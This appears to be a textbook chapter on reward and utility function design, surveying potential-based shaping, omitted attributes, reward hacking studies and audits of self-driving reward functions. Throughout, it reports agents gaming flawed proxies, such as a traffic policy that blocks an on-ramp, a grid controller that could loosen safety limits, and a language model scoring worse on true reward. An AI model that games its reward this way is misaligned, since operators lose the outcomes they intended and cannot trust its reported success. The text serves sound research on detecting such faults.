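Designers have a good reason to reward means. An agent that learns by trial and error may take a very long time to repair a database by accident, and points for progress help it to learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such points without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of:

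F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains if the potential is zero when the task ends, or if the task never ends, because discounting then shrinks the last term towards zero. This remaining term depends only on where the agent starts, so the extra rewards change every policy's return by the same amount and don't affect how the policies rank.

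In the database example, the potential could be −1 while an alert is open and 0 after the task ends. Closing an alert when another appears immediately would then earn 0.95 × (−1) + 1 = 0.05 points instead of 1. Doing this forever would earn 0.05 × 20 = 1. Repairing the fault would earn the original 10 points plus 0.95 × 0 + 1 = 1, a total of 11. The agent would repair the fault, because the potential adds one point to each option and so leaves their ranking the same as under a reward function that pays only for the repair.

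Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" to extra rewards that do not have this form. In one case that Marklund and colleagues describe, a simulated cyclist received points for moving closer to a goal and learned to circle it at varying distances. With a potential based on distance, the cyclist would lose points for moving away, so circling would bring no net gain. The three-situation example also works if the designer uses the value of each situation as its potential. The expert's knowledge that one situation leads to another is therefore harmless as a potential, but it causes the worst possible outcome when the designer uses it directly as a reward.

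*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that no other form of extra reward, apart from positive rescaling, is safe in every environment. A designer who uses a different form must know something about the environment that rules out harmful loops.

Adding rewards based on a potential doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward function, so it can't correct mistakes in that function. For example, it doesn't help if the repair reward fails to distinguish a proper repair from one that deletes half the records. The potential also has to be the same for every way the task can end, or the agent gains by choosing an ending with a high potential. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning methods, adding these rewards has the same effect as using the potentials as the learner's first estimates.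 The rewards therefore give a learning agent a head start, but an agent that solves its influence diagram exactly doesn't need them.

### Leaving out an attribute

Suppose another department runs its monthly reports on the same server as the database. The expert never mentions this, because no engineer would let the database take all the server's capacity. The designer's utility function covers interrupted work, data and the engineer's time, but not the reports. If taking capacity from the reports makes the database even slightly faster, the agent will keep taking it until the reports stop running.

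Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions such an omission must eventually do harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes and prefers more of each, but increasing any attribute uses up some of a shared resource. The agent's utility function includes only some of these attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to raise its utility as far as possible.

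Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system maximises only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible course of events. The starting values are illustrative, and no attribute can fall below zero.

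| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, true utility rises along with the proxy, because revenue and engagement started very low. An operator who checked the results midway would think the utility function was good. After that, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain in revenue and engagement.

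In general, true utility ends up below any given level, whichever attributes the designer has included. This result depends on several assumptions. One is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table, diversity and well-being cannot go below zero, so true utility never drops below 14.1. Another is that the attributes compete for resources. If the other department's reports ran on their own server, the agent would gain nothing by stopping them.

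The theorem also requires compactness, meaning that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes impossible or makes the world worse. This is usually true if increasing an attribute brings less and less benefit, or requires giving up more and more of other attributes. It fails if the exchange rate is constant. Suppose the agent can always trade one unit of an omitted attribute, worth 1 point, for one unit of an included attribute, worth 2. Every trade then raises true utility.

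Finally, the agent has to maximize the same incomplete function as far as it can. In the example, stopping midway would have given the best result, but the agent could not have known this from its utility function.

Competition for resources is common because servers, money and time are limited, but unlimited losses are less common. In the server example, the most the company can lose through the missing attribute is the value of the reports, which may be small. A designer can therefore rank possible omissions by how bad each attribute could get if the agent ignored it completely.

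### Counting the same harm twice

An attribute can also get too much weight because it is counted twice. Suppose the noon restart, which comes before the evening backup, has a 5 percent chance of losing changes worth 1,000 points. The calculation already includes the expected loss of 50 points, but the designer subtracts another 50 for any restart before the backup. If the restart would save 80 points' worth of interrupted work, the company would want it, but the agent refuses because it subtracts 100 points for the risk. The agent still chooses correctly when the savings are below 50 or above 100 points, so a few tests on easy cases would probably not reveal the error.

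A designer can also count the same harm twice, once in a probability and once in a utility. Numbers like MYCIN's certainty factors often mix probability with harm, so this can happen when a designer copies them into chance nodes and then enters the harm in a utility node.

Something similar can happen with a program trained to estimate probabilities. Suppose the database agent has to decide whether to call an engineer because a fault may be damaging the data. Missing real damage costs 9 points and a needless call costs 1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, sets out two ways to take these costs into account. One is to train the program to estimate the probability q accurately and then call the engineer if:

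q ≥ (cost of a needless call) / (cost of a needless call + cost of a miss) = 1/10

The other is to give real damage nine times as much weight in training. The program then reports an inflated number instead of q:

s = 9q / (9q + 1 − q)

The agent should call the engineer if s is at least 0.5, which again happens when q is at least 0.1. Either method alone gives the right decision. But if one person weights the training and another sets the threshold on s to 0.1, the agent calls the engineer whenever q is above about 0.012. That would be correct if a miss were 81 (9 × 9) times as bad as a needless call. At a 5 percent chance of damage, the agent calls the engineer at an expected loss of 0.95, although the expected loss from not calling is only 0.45.

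Gans argues for keeping preferences out of the training in most cases. Under certain conditions on how the program learns, this is at least as good as building them in for every decision based on expected utility, and the operator can change the threshold later without retraining the program. The main exception is when people find it hard to turn a probability into a decision, and building in the preferences can help them. This argument is another reason for designers of influence diagrams to keep beliefs in the chance nodes and harms in the utility nodes.

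### Rules that hold only in familiar situations

Experts learn their rules from situations that they and their colleagues create. In a company where engineers close alerts by fixing faults, having few open alerts is a good sign that the database is healthy. The expert's observation was correct for a database that engineers maintained, but the sign becomes unreliable when an agent can mute alerts without fixing the faults.

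Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this idea. They start from a base policy, such as the way people normally do the task. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations and actions that occur under the base policy:

r = average of [(proxy − its mean) / its standard deviation] × [(true reward − its mean) / its standard deviation]

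Reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The correlation covers only situations that occur under the base policy, so the proxy can be completely wrong in others. The definition excludes proxies that were unreasonable from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

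In one example, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic on a motorway. The true goal is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But a policy trained to maximise average speed blocks the on-ramp, so cars already on the motorway no longer have to slow down for others to join, while those on the ramp wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so no record of normal traffic would have shown that speed was a bad measure.

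Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five environments they tested. These are the median true rewards over five training runs, where higher is better and each row has its own scale:

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin for diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
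| Language model's answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not tested |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The experiments used environments where reward hacking was already known to occur, so the results support the definition but don't show how often a reasonable proxy fails.

They also prove how much protection a correlation gives. Let D measure how far a policy's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. (D is the chi-squared divergence, which is zero if they are the same and grows quickly if the new policy often does things that were rare before.) With improvements over the base policy measured in standard deviations:

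true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the proxy improves by 2. If D is 9, the true reward must improve by at least 0.77. If D is 100, the lower bound is −2.6, so the true reward may fall. The theorem gives no guarantee if the new policy does something that never happened under the base policy, such as muting alerts if no engineer has ever done it.

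### What stronger agents exposed

A weak agent may never find the flaw in its utility function. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic study of what happens as agents improve. They used four environments: traffic, pandemic rules, insulin for diabetes and the video game Riverraid. For these they wrote nine flawed proxies, trained agents of different sizes on each, and measured the true reward. Their proxies contained three types of error:

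| Type of error | Example | Proxies | True reward fell in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right attributes with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological: different attributes for the same idea | Average speed instead of journey time | 4 | 3 |
| Scope: the right attribute in too small an area | Speed measured only near the on-ramp | 1 | 1 |

Larger models often achieved more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped suddenly once the model reached a certain size. With average speed as the proxy, smaller models let the car on the ramp join the motorway, while larger ones stopped it. Such changes were hard to predict from the smaller models' results. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the environments, including some where hacking occurred.

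Pan and colleagues varied training time and the precision of the agent's control as well as model size. In Riverraid, more training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the proxy's only flaw was too small a penalty for jerky movement. In traffic, the true reward fell when the agent could control its acceleration more precisely. But more capable agents did not always do worse. When the researchers rewarded a Riverraid plane for surviving without shooting, larger models flew more skilfully and also scored more points in the actual game.

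The results also depend on which function the researchers call the true one. In the insulin environment, Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, because a poorer patient might choose the cheapest plan. Larger models reduced the risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritized cost. A failure by one study's standard could therefore be close to the goal in the other, and only the operator can decide which standard is right.

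These agents were small by today's standards, but later work confirmed the general pattern, including experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues in three of the same environments. Dharna and colleagues reported in 2026 that modern models trained on large parts of the internet have not solved the problem and can make it worse.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what happens when an agent is extremely capable. They give the example of a program that manages an electricity grid and has to minimise outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program could reduce them by loosening the safety limits that trigger them, which would risk a much larger blackout. A designer can forbid this trick, but there may be too many others to list.

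Their main theorem shows that a safe utility function must contain at least k/p bits of information about the true preferences. The value p is the highest probability with which the agent could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and k is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. Suppose true utility runs from 0 to 1, anything below 0.5 is a catastrophe, and pursuing an arbitrary goal gives about 0.01. Then k is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer needs at least 2.3 billion bits, which would take at least that many yes-or-no answers from the expert.

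The theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. Expert rules do give such information, since "data loss is the worst thing that can happen" covers many outcomes. A second version of the theorem allows groups of equally good outcomes, and p becomes the probability of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. But if the designer could describe one large group of safe outcomes that the agent can nearly always reach, p would be close to 1 and the limit would be only a few bits. It is difficult to describe such a group without including anything harmful.

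The same paper also shows that, under a mild condition, even a very small amount of information about the true preferences allows some proxy to improve on doing nothing, provided that the agent optimises it only to a limited degree. In the recommender example, too, true utility is highest midway through optimisation.

### How rare a perfectly safe proxy is

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a stricter standard than Laidlaw and colleagues. They call a proxy and a true reward function hackable if there are any two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

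J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

Improving the proxy return can reduce the true return only if some policy has a higher expected return, J, than another under the proxy function but a lower one under the true function. A tie under either function does not count.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans any combination of three rooms and receives points for each:

| True points (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy points | Hackable? |
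|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy puts the attic above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy puts the attic and bedroom above the kitchen |

The two safe proxies stop being safe if the robot's actions can involve chance. In the third row, the proxy gives 1 point to cleaning the attic for certain and 0.9 to a 90 percent chance of cleaning the kitchen, while the true values are 1 and 1.8.

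Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including those that act at random, a pair of functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not help. If the set of policies is finite, other unhackable pairs always exist, as in the table. The main result resembles the uniqueness part of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem.

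Almost every utility function that a designer writes is therefore hackable, but the agent will not necessarily do harm. Two policies can make a pair of utility functions hackable even if the agent would choose neither policy. For example, the cleaning robot cleans all three rooms under any positive weights if it has enough time. Skalse and colleagues consider their own definition arguably too strict. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition compares only the optimised policy with the base policy, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it as the less strict of the two.

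### When rough weights are good enough

In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that simple sums of relevant factors, even with equal weights, often predict about as well as sums with carefully fitted weights, and better than expert judgment. If this also applied to utility functions, designers could worry much less about exact weights.

In the cleaning robot example, equal weights rank all sets of rooms acceptably when the true points are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not when the kitchen is worth 3. Rough weights are safe in this example as long as no single attribute outweighs several others combined. A database that can lose all its data fails this condition because that loss outweighs several other attributes combined.

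Rough weights also work better when options that are good in one respect tend to be good in others. Suppose an outcome has two attributes on the same scale, and the first should have three times the weight of the second. The table gives the correlation between the correct score and a score with equal weights.

| Correlation between the two attributes | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|
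| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.8 | 0.55 |

Test scores used to predict students' grades are usually positively correlated, because students who do well on one test tend to do well on others. An agent that searches for the best action is more likely to face a trade-off between two attributes. Once it discards every option that is worse than another on both attributes, any remaining option that is better on one is worse on the other, so the weights decide the choice.

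Dawes's argument is also about weights for factors that someone has already chosen well. It does not cover cases where an attribute is missing, a measure stops tracking its goal, or the agent can collect the same reward repeatedly. The experiments by Pan and colleagues fit this distinction. As models grew, the true reward fell under only one of the four proxies with wrong weights, but under four of the five with wrong or restricted measures. Nine proxies are too few to establish a general rule, and longer training in Riverraid turned a harmless error in the weights into a harmful one. Still, a designer with limited time will probably gain more by looking for missing attributes and for rewards attached to means rather than goals than by refining the weights, except for the weight of a catastrophe such as losing all the data.

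## Does the utility function rank outcomes and risks as its operators do?

A designer can find some of these faults before running an agent by imagining a few courses of events, calculating the utility of each, and checking whether the operators would rank them in the same order. In the most detailed audit of this kind, Knox and colleagues examined reward functions that researchers had written for self-driving cars. They posted the study in 2021 and published a revised version in a journal in 2023.

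### Nineteen publications and eight checks

The audit covers 19 publications on cars that learn to drive by reinforcement learning. Knox and colleagues included every such paper they found at leading robotics and machine learning venues, added some from driving venues, and arbitrarily picked ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount, time step and the conditions that end a drive. The researchers behind the other nine supplied the missing details.

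| Check | A reward function fails if | Result for driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | it rewards ways of driving, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 publications rewarded ways of driving |
| Preference order | it ranks two trajectories differently from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 functions failed |
| Indifference point | it allows more risk than people accept | All 9 failed |
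| Learnable loopholes | a trained agent earns reward by misbehaving | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | an outcome that matters does not count | All 10 failed |
| Redundant attributes | two attributes measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | the designer adjusted it until the agent behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process had done this |
| Incomplete description | the publication leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 failed |

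In the 2021 version, failing any of the top four checks shows a definite fault, and failing any of the other four is only a warning. The 2023 version changes missing attributes from a warning to a definite fault.

The reward functions in the 13 publications added or subtracted points for heuristics such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight, overtaking, or not changing lanes. Two more publications were borderline. Such rewards can change which policy is best. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the ten publications studied closely, and none of the eight separated these points from the real objective. One of the eight, about a racing game, reported that the cars did not take the best path because they always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

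The result for missing attributes depends more on judgment, because Knox and colleagues compared each function with their own list of what matters in driving. For example, one function penalized acceleration and travel time, which a generous reader might accept as covering fuel.

### A crash or a parked car

To test the preference order, the designer needs two trajectories that people clearly rank. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They assumed that any reasonable group of people would prefer the parked car. They could test nine of the ten functions, because a collision seemed impossible in the other function's task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. The table shows rounded returns for seven of the nine functions.

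| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, a system called CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, a system called LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

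Only the last two rank the crash below the parked car. (The study prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but its later results fit a return of about −2,342, which also follows from the reward function.)

In the CARLA function, each metre of progress adds 1 point, leaving the lane completely subtracts 2, and total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002. The car has earned about 500 points by the time it crashes and loses only about 2 of them. The function with a separate motion planner fails mainly because it subtracts points for every second the car drives below the desired speed, so standing still for six minutes loses far more points than a collision.

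These returns depend on assumptions about speed and route length, which Knox and colleagues list for each function. They expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same overall result. In the highway task the car cannot stop, so they assumed that not sending it out is worth 0.

A utility function can rank one pair of outcomes as its operators do and still misrank another. The intersection function subtracts 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a crash, so waiting for 200 seconds loses as many points as crashing. The simulated drives end after 20 seconds, so the agent never faces that choice, but a car stuck behind a fallen tree on a real road could.

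Designers can compare whole policies in the same way. Suppose a taxi service earns points for the share of each route it covers. One service always drops its passengers halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both earn the same average score, but Knox and colleagues would certainly choose the second for their own commutes.

### From returns to kilometres per collision

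The two functions that passed this test could still allow too much risk. To find out, Knox and colleagues calculated their indifference points. Let A be the crash, B the parked car and C the safe arrival. As in a standard gamble, p is the chance of C at the indifference point:

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

Solving for p gives:

p = [G(B) − G(A)] / [G(C) − G(A)]

Few operators could say whether 0.96 is a sensible value for p, so the study converts it into a distance:

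kilometres per collision = [p / (1 − p) + 0.5] × length of the route

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips for each crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash.

An invented utility function for a 10-kilometre route gives 10 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash. The agent is indifferent between driving and staying parked when its probability of arriving is 100/110, or about 0.909, which means ten successful trips for each crash. Counting the crashed trip as half the route, that is (10 + 0.5) × 10 = 105 kilometres per collision. The agent would rather drive than stay parked as long as it crashed less than once every 105 kilometres. To require 100,000 kilometres per collision, the penalty would have to be about 100,000 points, though one of ten times the reward for arriving may have seemed severe to the designer.

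The result was 0.11 kilometres per collision for the intersection function and 1.02 for LeTS-Drive. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with estimates for American drivers, based on crashes reported to the police. For a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, they multiplied the crash risk of that age group by 37. LeTS-Drive's function, the strictest of the nine, allows a crash rate about 2,000 times that of the drunk teenager. Even the drunk teenager is a lenient standard, since American law bans drunk driving at any age.

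The comparison is rough because the LeTS-Drive collision happens at about 5 kilometres per hour, and many human collisions at that speed would never be reported to the police. But such differences would have to be very large to account for a factor of 2,000.

The same conversion works for the database agent. The earlier utilities of 100, 90 and −1,000 allow one data loss in 110 restarts. If the database needs a restart every week, that means one loss about every two years. The company can judge that rate much more easily than a utility of −1,000.

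### Would a realistic penalty stop the agent from learning?

Researchers have a reason to keep crash penalties low. An untrained car crashes constantly, so with a heavy penalty it may correctly learn that its driving is too dangerous, stay parked, and never improve.

Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty a learner can cope with depends on how well it drives, whereas the true reward function describes the task and should not change with the learner's skill. In the invented example, a beginner that crashes every 20 kilometres will prefer driving to parking only if the penalty for a crash is below 15 points, which is far too low for a car on a public road. The designer can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves, or begin training from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

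This is an argument, not an experimental result. The study lists as future work a demonstration that agents can learn from a function that passes the checks. *RLVP* (2026) provides some evidence from agents that issue commands. Adding a penalty cut their destructive actions to a sixth of their previous level, and the agents issued more productive commands, so they had not just become passive. *RLVP* recommends such a penalty only if it applies to a specific, verifiable action, the reward for the outcome remains the main reason to finish the task, the agent gets credit for the acceptable alternative, and the agent can find that alternative early in training. A car that cannot yet steer around an obstacle would not meet the last condition.

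The eight teams that described their process all wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, and changed the weights or attributes until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues suggest this is why they saw no spectacular loopholes, since the teams would have noticed them and adjusted the function. But a weight that helps one learning algorithm during a short training run may not reflect anyone's view of an acceptable crash rate.

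### What the checks leave open

The results describe the reward functions as written. The trained cars did not necessarily crash at these rates, because a learning algorithm may never find the policy that its reward function ranks highest. Most of the ten functions were for simulators or games, and Knox and colleagues say that road safety standards should not apply to the racing game.

These returns were calculated without discounting, although nearly all the publications used it in training. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a crash 30 seconds away counts for only 5 percent of its full penalty. The trained agent may therefore give even less weight to a distant crash than the written function implies.

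A single wrongly ranked pair proves that a utility function has a fault, but ranking three trajectories correctly doesn't prove that it has none, because all the others remain untested. The database agent's utility function could rank full service, degraded service and data loss correctly and still leave out the other department's reports. Checking for missing attributes would reveal the omission only if somebody thought of the reports. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how closely a utility function fits the interests of the people it affects.

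### When the people affected disagree

Almost everybody would rather leave a car parked than have it crash, so that test avoids disagreement, but people disagree about many other choices. A passenger in a hurry and a cyclist on the same road may want the car to drive at different speeds. Manufacturers, taxi companies, regulators and local residents have interests too, and Knox and colleagues expect the right weights to differ between vehicles and regions. They suggest writing several reward functions, or giving a single function information about the context, though somebody still has to choose the weights for each context.

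Regulators could decide. The comparison with teenage drivers relies on them indirectly, by using the law as a guide to the risk that society accepts. But official measures of self-driving cars cover only a small part of what matters. California requires companies to report the miles driven per disengagement, which occurs when the self-driving mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A nervous safety driver who often takes over makes this figure worse but may prevent collisions. The measure also leaves out comfort, fuel and most other attributes.

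Knox and colleagues also propose measuring everything in money. A trip's utility would be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone it affects, with prices for other outcomes based on what people would pay for them. Some of these prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $11.60.

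A common unit lets the agent add gains and losses, but the result can still be unfair. Suppose a shortcut saves a passenger time worth $15 and exposes a pedestrian to that one-in-a-million risk. The total rises by $3.40, so the agent takes the shortcut, although the pedestrian gets nothing in return. The amount people would pay also depends on how much money they have, as with Bernoulli's lottery ticket.

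Even drivers disagree about what counts as good driving. *StyleDrive* (2025) criticizes a common driving score for measuring every car's progress against the same rule-based planner. Its own score compares the car with a human driver in the same situation and penalizes it for covering more or less distance. The standard can then differ between hesitant and assertive drivers, but it still doesn't reflect the preferences of people outside the car.

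If the operators disagree about which of two trajectories is better, the designer cannot call either ranking a fault. For the database, the staff may care most about interruptions, while the customers care most about their data. The company has to decide between them before the designer can use the pair as a test.

### Later audits

Reviews of driving since 2021 have found similar weaknesses by other methods. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, criticize the common use of one fixed penalty for every collision, which makes a low-speed scrape as bad as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Nine of the publications they reviewed left out comfort entirely. Some terms for speed or distance would even reward a car for driving away from its destination. The review also warns that a car may crash into an obstacle because waiting is penalized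 more heavily, but this example comes from the earlier audit, so it is not independent confirmation. It calls for a standard way to validate reward functions. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) attributes such behaviour to engineers' poor understanding of reward functions and proposes formally verifying them before training. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) still describes the usual safety terms as too simple for real traffic.

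Another approach is to check whether good human driving scores well. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, a widely used set of rules for rating planned drives of about four seconds. Trained human drivers averaged 0.92 out of 1 on one set of scenes and 0.90 on another. Their safety scores were nearly perfect, but they lost points for lane keeping, progress and comfort. The lane rule gives 0 to any car that stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even if it is passing a stopped vehicle.

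Song and colleagues then collected pairs in which a human's drive and an alternative differed in these scores. The study's main author judged the pairs and discarded unclear cases. When lane keeping conflicted with progress, the judge preferred the human's drive in 608 of 663 pairs (91.7 percent), including cases where the human kept to the lane and made less progress. When only progress differed, the judge preferred the human's drive in 60.4 percent of 503 pairs. The researchers also looked for pairs that the score was likely to get wrong, so these figures do not measure how often it fails in ordinary traffic.

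*DriveJudge* (2026) uses 862 pairs from this collection to rate driving metrics by how often they give the preferred drive the higher score. It too removes pairs without a clear preference, which leaves out many of the cases where people might disagree.

The score that Song and colleagues studied does handle crashes better than the functions in the 2021 audit. It multiplies the rest of the score by 0 if the car causes a collision, so no amount of progress can make up for one. *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, similarly sets the whole reward to zero if the agent fails any safety-critical criterion.

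Such a rule ranks a crash below a parked car, but it can still allow far too much risk. Suppose a crash scores 0, a parked car 0.7 and a perfect drive 1. The indifference point is then 0.7, and an agent that maximises its average score will accept up to a 30 percent chance of crashing rather than stay parked. To limit that chance to one in 100,000, the parked car would have to score 0.99999. So a designer who uses such a rule still has to calculate the indifference point.

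None of this shows that an agent trained on a function that fails a ranking test will behave worse. *CriticHack* (2026) provides some evidence from robotics, where a learned reward function scores a robot's attempts to handle the right object. The paper uses a check before training that compares the average reward for attempts with the wrong object to the average for the attempts they could replace. If the wrong-object attempts have the higher average, the check flags the function. Training with the flagged functions led to more wrong-object attempts than training with the true reward, and training with the others did not. Without a simulator, a person has to watch videos of the robot's attempts and label them. The check uses only attempts from before training, so it can miss mistakes that the robot learns later.

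## How can agreement with operators be measured?

If a utility function puts two trajectories in the wrong order, the designer knows it has a fault, but not how serious the fault is or whether a revised version is better. A score is more useful for judging both. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares an operator's ranking of trajectories with the ranking that a utility function implies.

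### Counting agreements

The operator first compares pairs of trajectories and says which one is better, or that both are equally good. The designer then calculates the return of each trajectory and notes which one in each pair the utility function ranks higher. The score is:

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)]

Kendall's tau-b measures how closely the utility function's ranking matches the operator's. It equals (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)), where P is the number of pairs that the operator and the utility function put in the same order, Q is the number they put in opposite orders, X is the number that only the utility function ties, and Y is the number that only the operator ties. It runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (the same ranking). If there are no ties, it is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so a score of 0.5 means that three pairs in four agree.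 The operator does not have to compare every possible pair.

Ties can indicate a missing attribute. For example, a utility function that ignores the other department's reports gives the same return to two nights that differ only in whether the reports ran. If the operator compares six pairs, and the function agrees on four and ties the other two, the score is 4/√(6 × 4) = 0.82.

The score counts all pairs equally, so ranking a crash above a parked car lowers it only as much as swapping two smooth drives. The designer should therefore look at which pairs the utility function and the operators rank differently, as well as at the total.

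### Why the test needs gambles

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with a self-driving car. A successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. An operator who ranks these three outcomes in the same order agrees with the function on all three pairs, so the score is 1.

Adding a gamble with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash can lower the score. The gamble's expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked. If the operator would rather leave the car parked than accept that risk, only five of the six pairs agree, and the score falls to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

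The three sure outcomes could not have exposed this fault, because any negative return for a crash puts them in the same order. A crash worth −1 would also have scored 1. A test without gambles checks only the ranking of outcomes, so it cannot detect a wrong scale.

One gamble is still a weak test. The function ranks this gamble below staying parked whenever a crash is worth less than −90. If the operator accepts at most one crash in 1,000 trips, a crash should be worth −9,990. A function that values a crash at −100 scores 1 on all six pairs, but its agent would drive even if it crashed on almost one trip in 11. The designer should therefore include gambles just above and just below the risk that the operator would accept.

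### Changes that do not affect the score

The score should stay the same if a change to the utility function makes no difference to the agent's choices. Muslimani and colleagues prove that it does for two kinds of change, in tasks that never end. One is to multiply every reward by the same positive number or add the same constant to each. (In tasks that end, adding a constant at every step favours longer trajectories.)

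The other is to add rewards based on a potential. This is safe only if the trajectories in each pair start in the same situation, or have the same probability of starting in each situation. Suppose one night starts with an open alert and has a return of 5, and another starts without one and has a return of 5.5. The designer adds a potential of −1 for an open alert and 0 otherwise. This subtracts the starting situation's potential from each return, so the first night's return rises to 6 and the second's stays at 5.5. The order of the two nights is reversed without any change to the agent's best policy.

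### How many comparisons are enough?

Muslimani and colleagues examined this in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. They scored 54 reward functions on small sets of trajectories and compared the results with scores from 1,200 trajectories.

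| Trajectories ranked | Pairs | Average correlation with scores from 1,200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.98 |

Twelve trajectories gave a fair estimate, partly because the researchers deliberately mixed poor, average and good behaviour. If all 12 had come from similar agents, the researchers could have missed faults elsewhere in the task.

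It is harder to tell whether the score predicts which trained agent people will prefer. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that, in a racing game, the score needed about 100 comparisons to predict this clearly better than guessing. The system in that study collected at most 40 (10 per round for up to four rounds), so the score probably contributed little to its results.

The comparisons should also be ones not used to derive the weights. Shi and Knox's weights fit all the expert's answers by construction, so they would score 1 on those answers even if one answer was a mistake.

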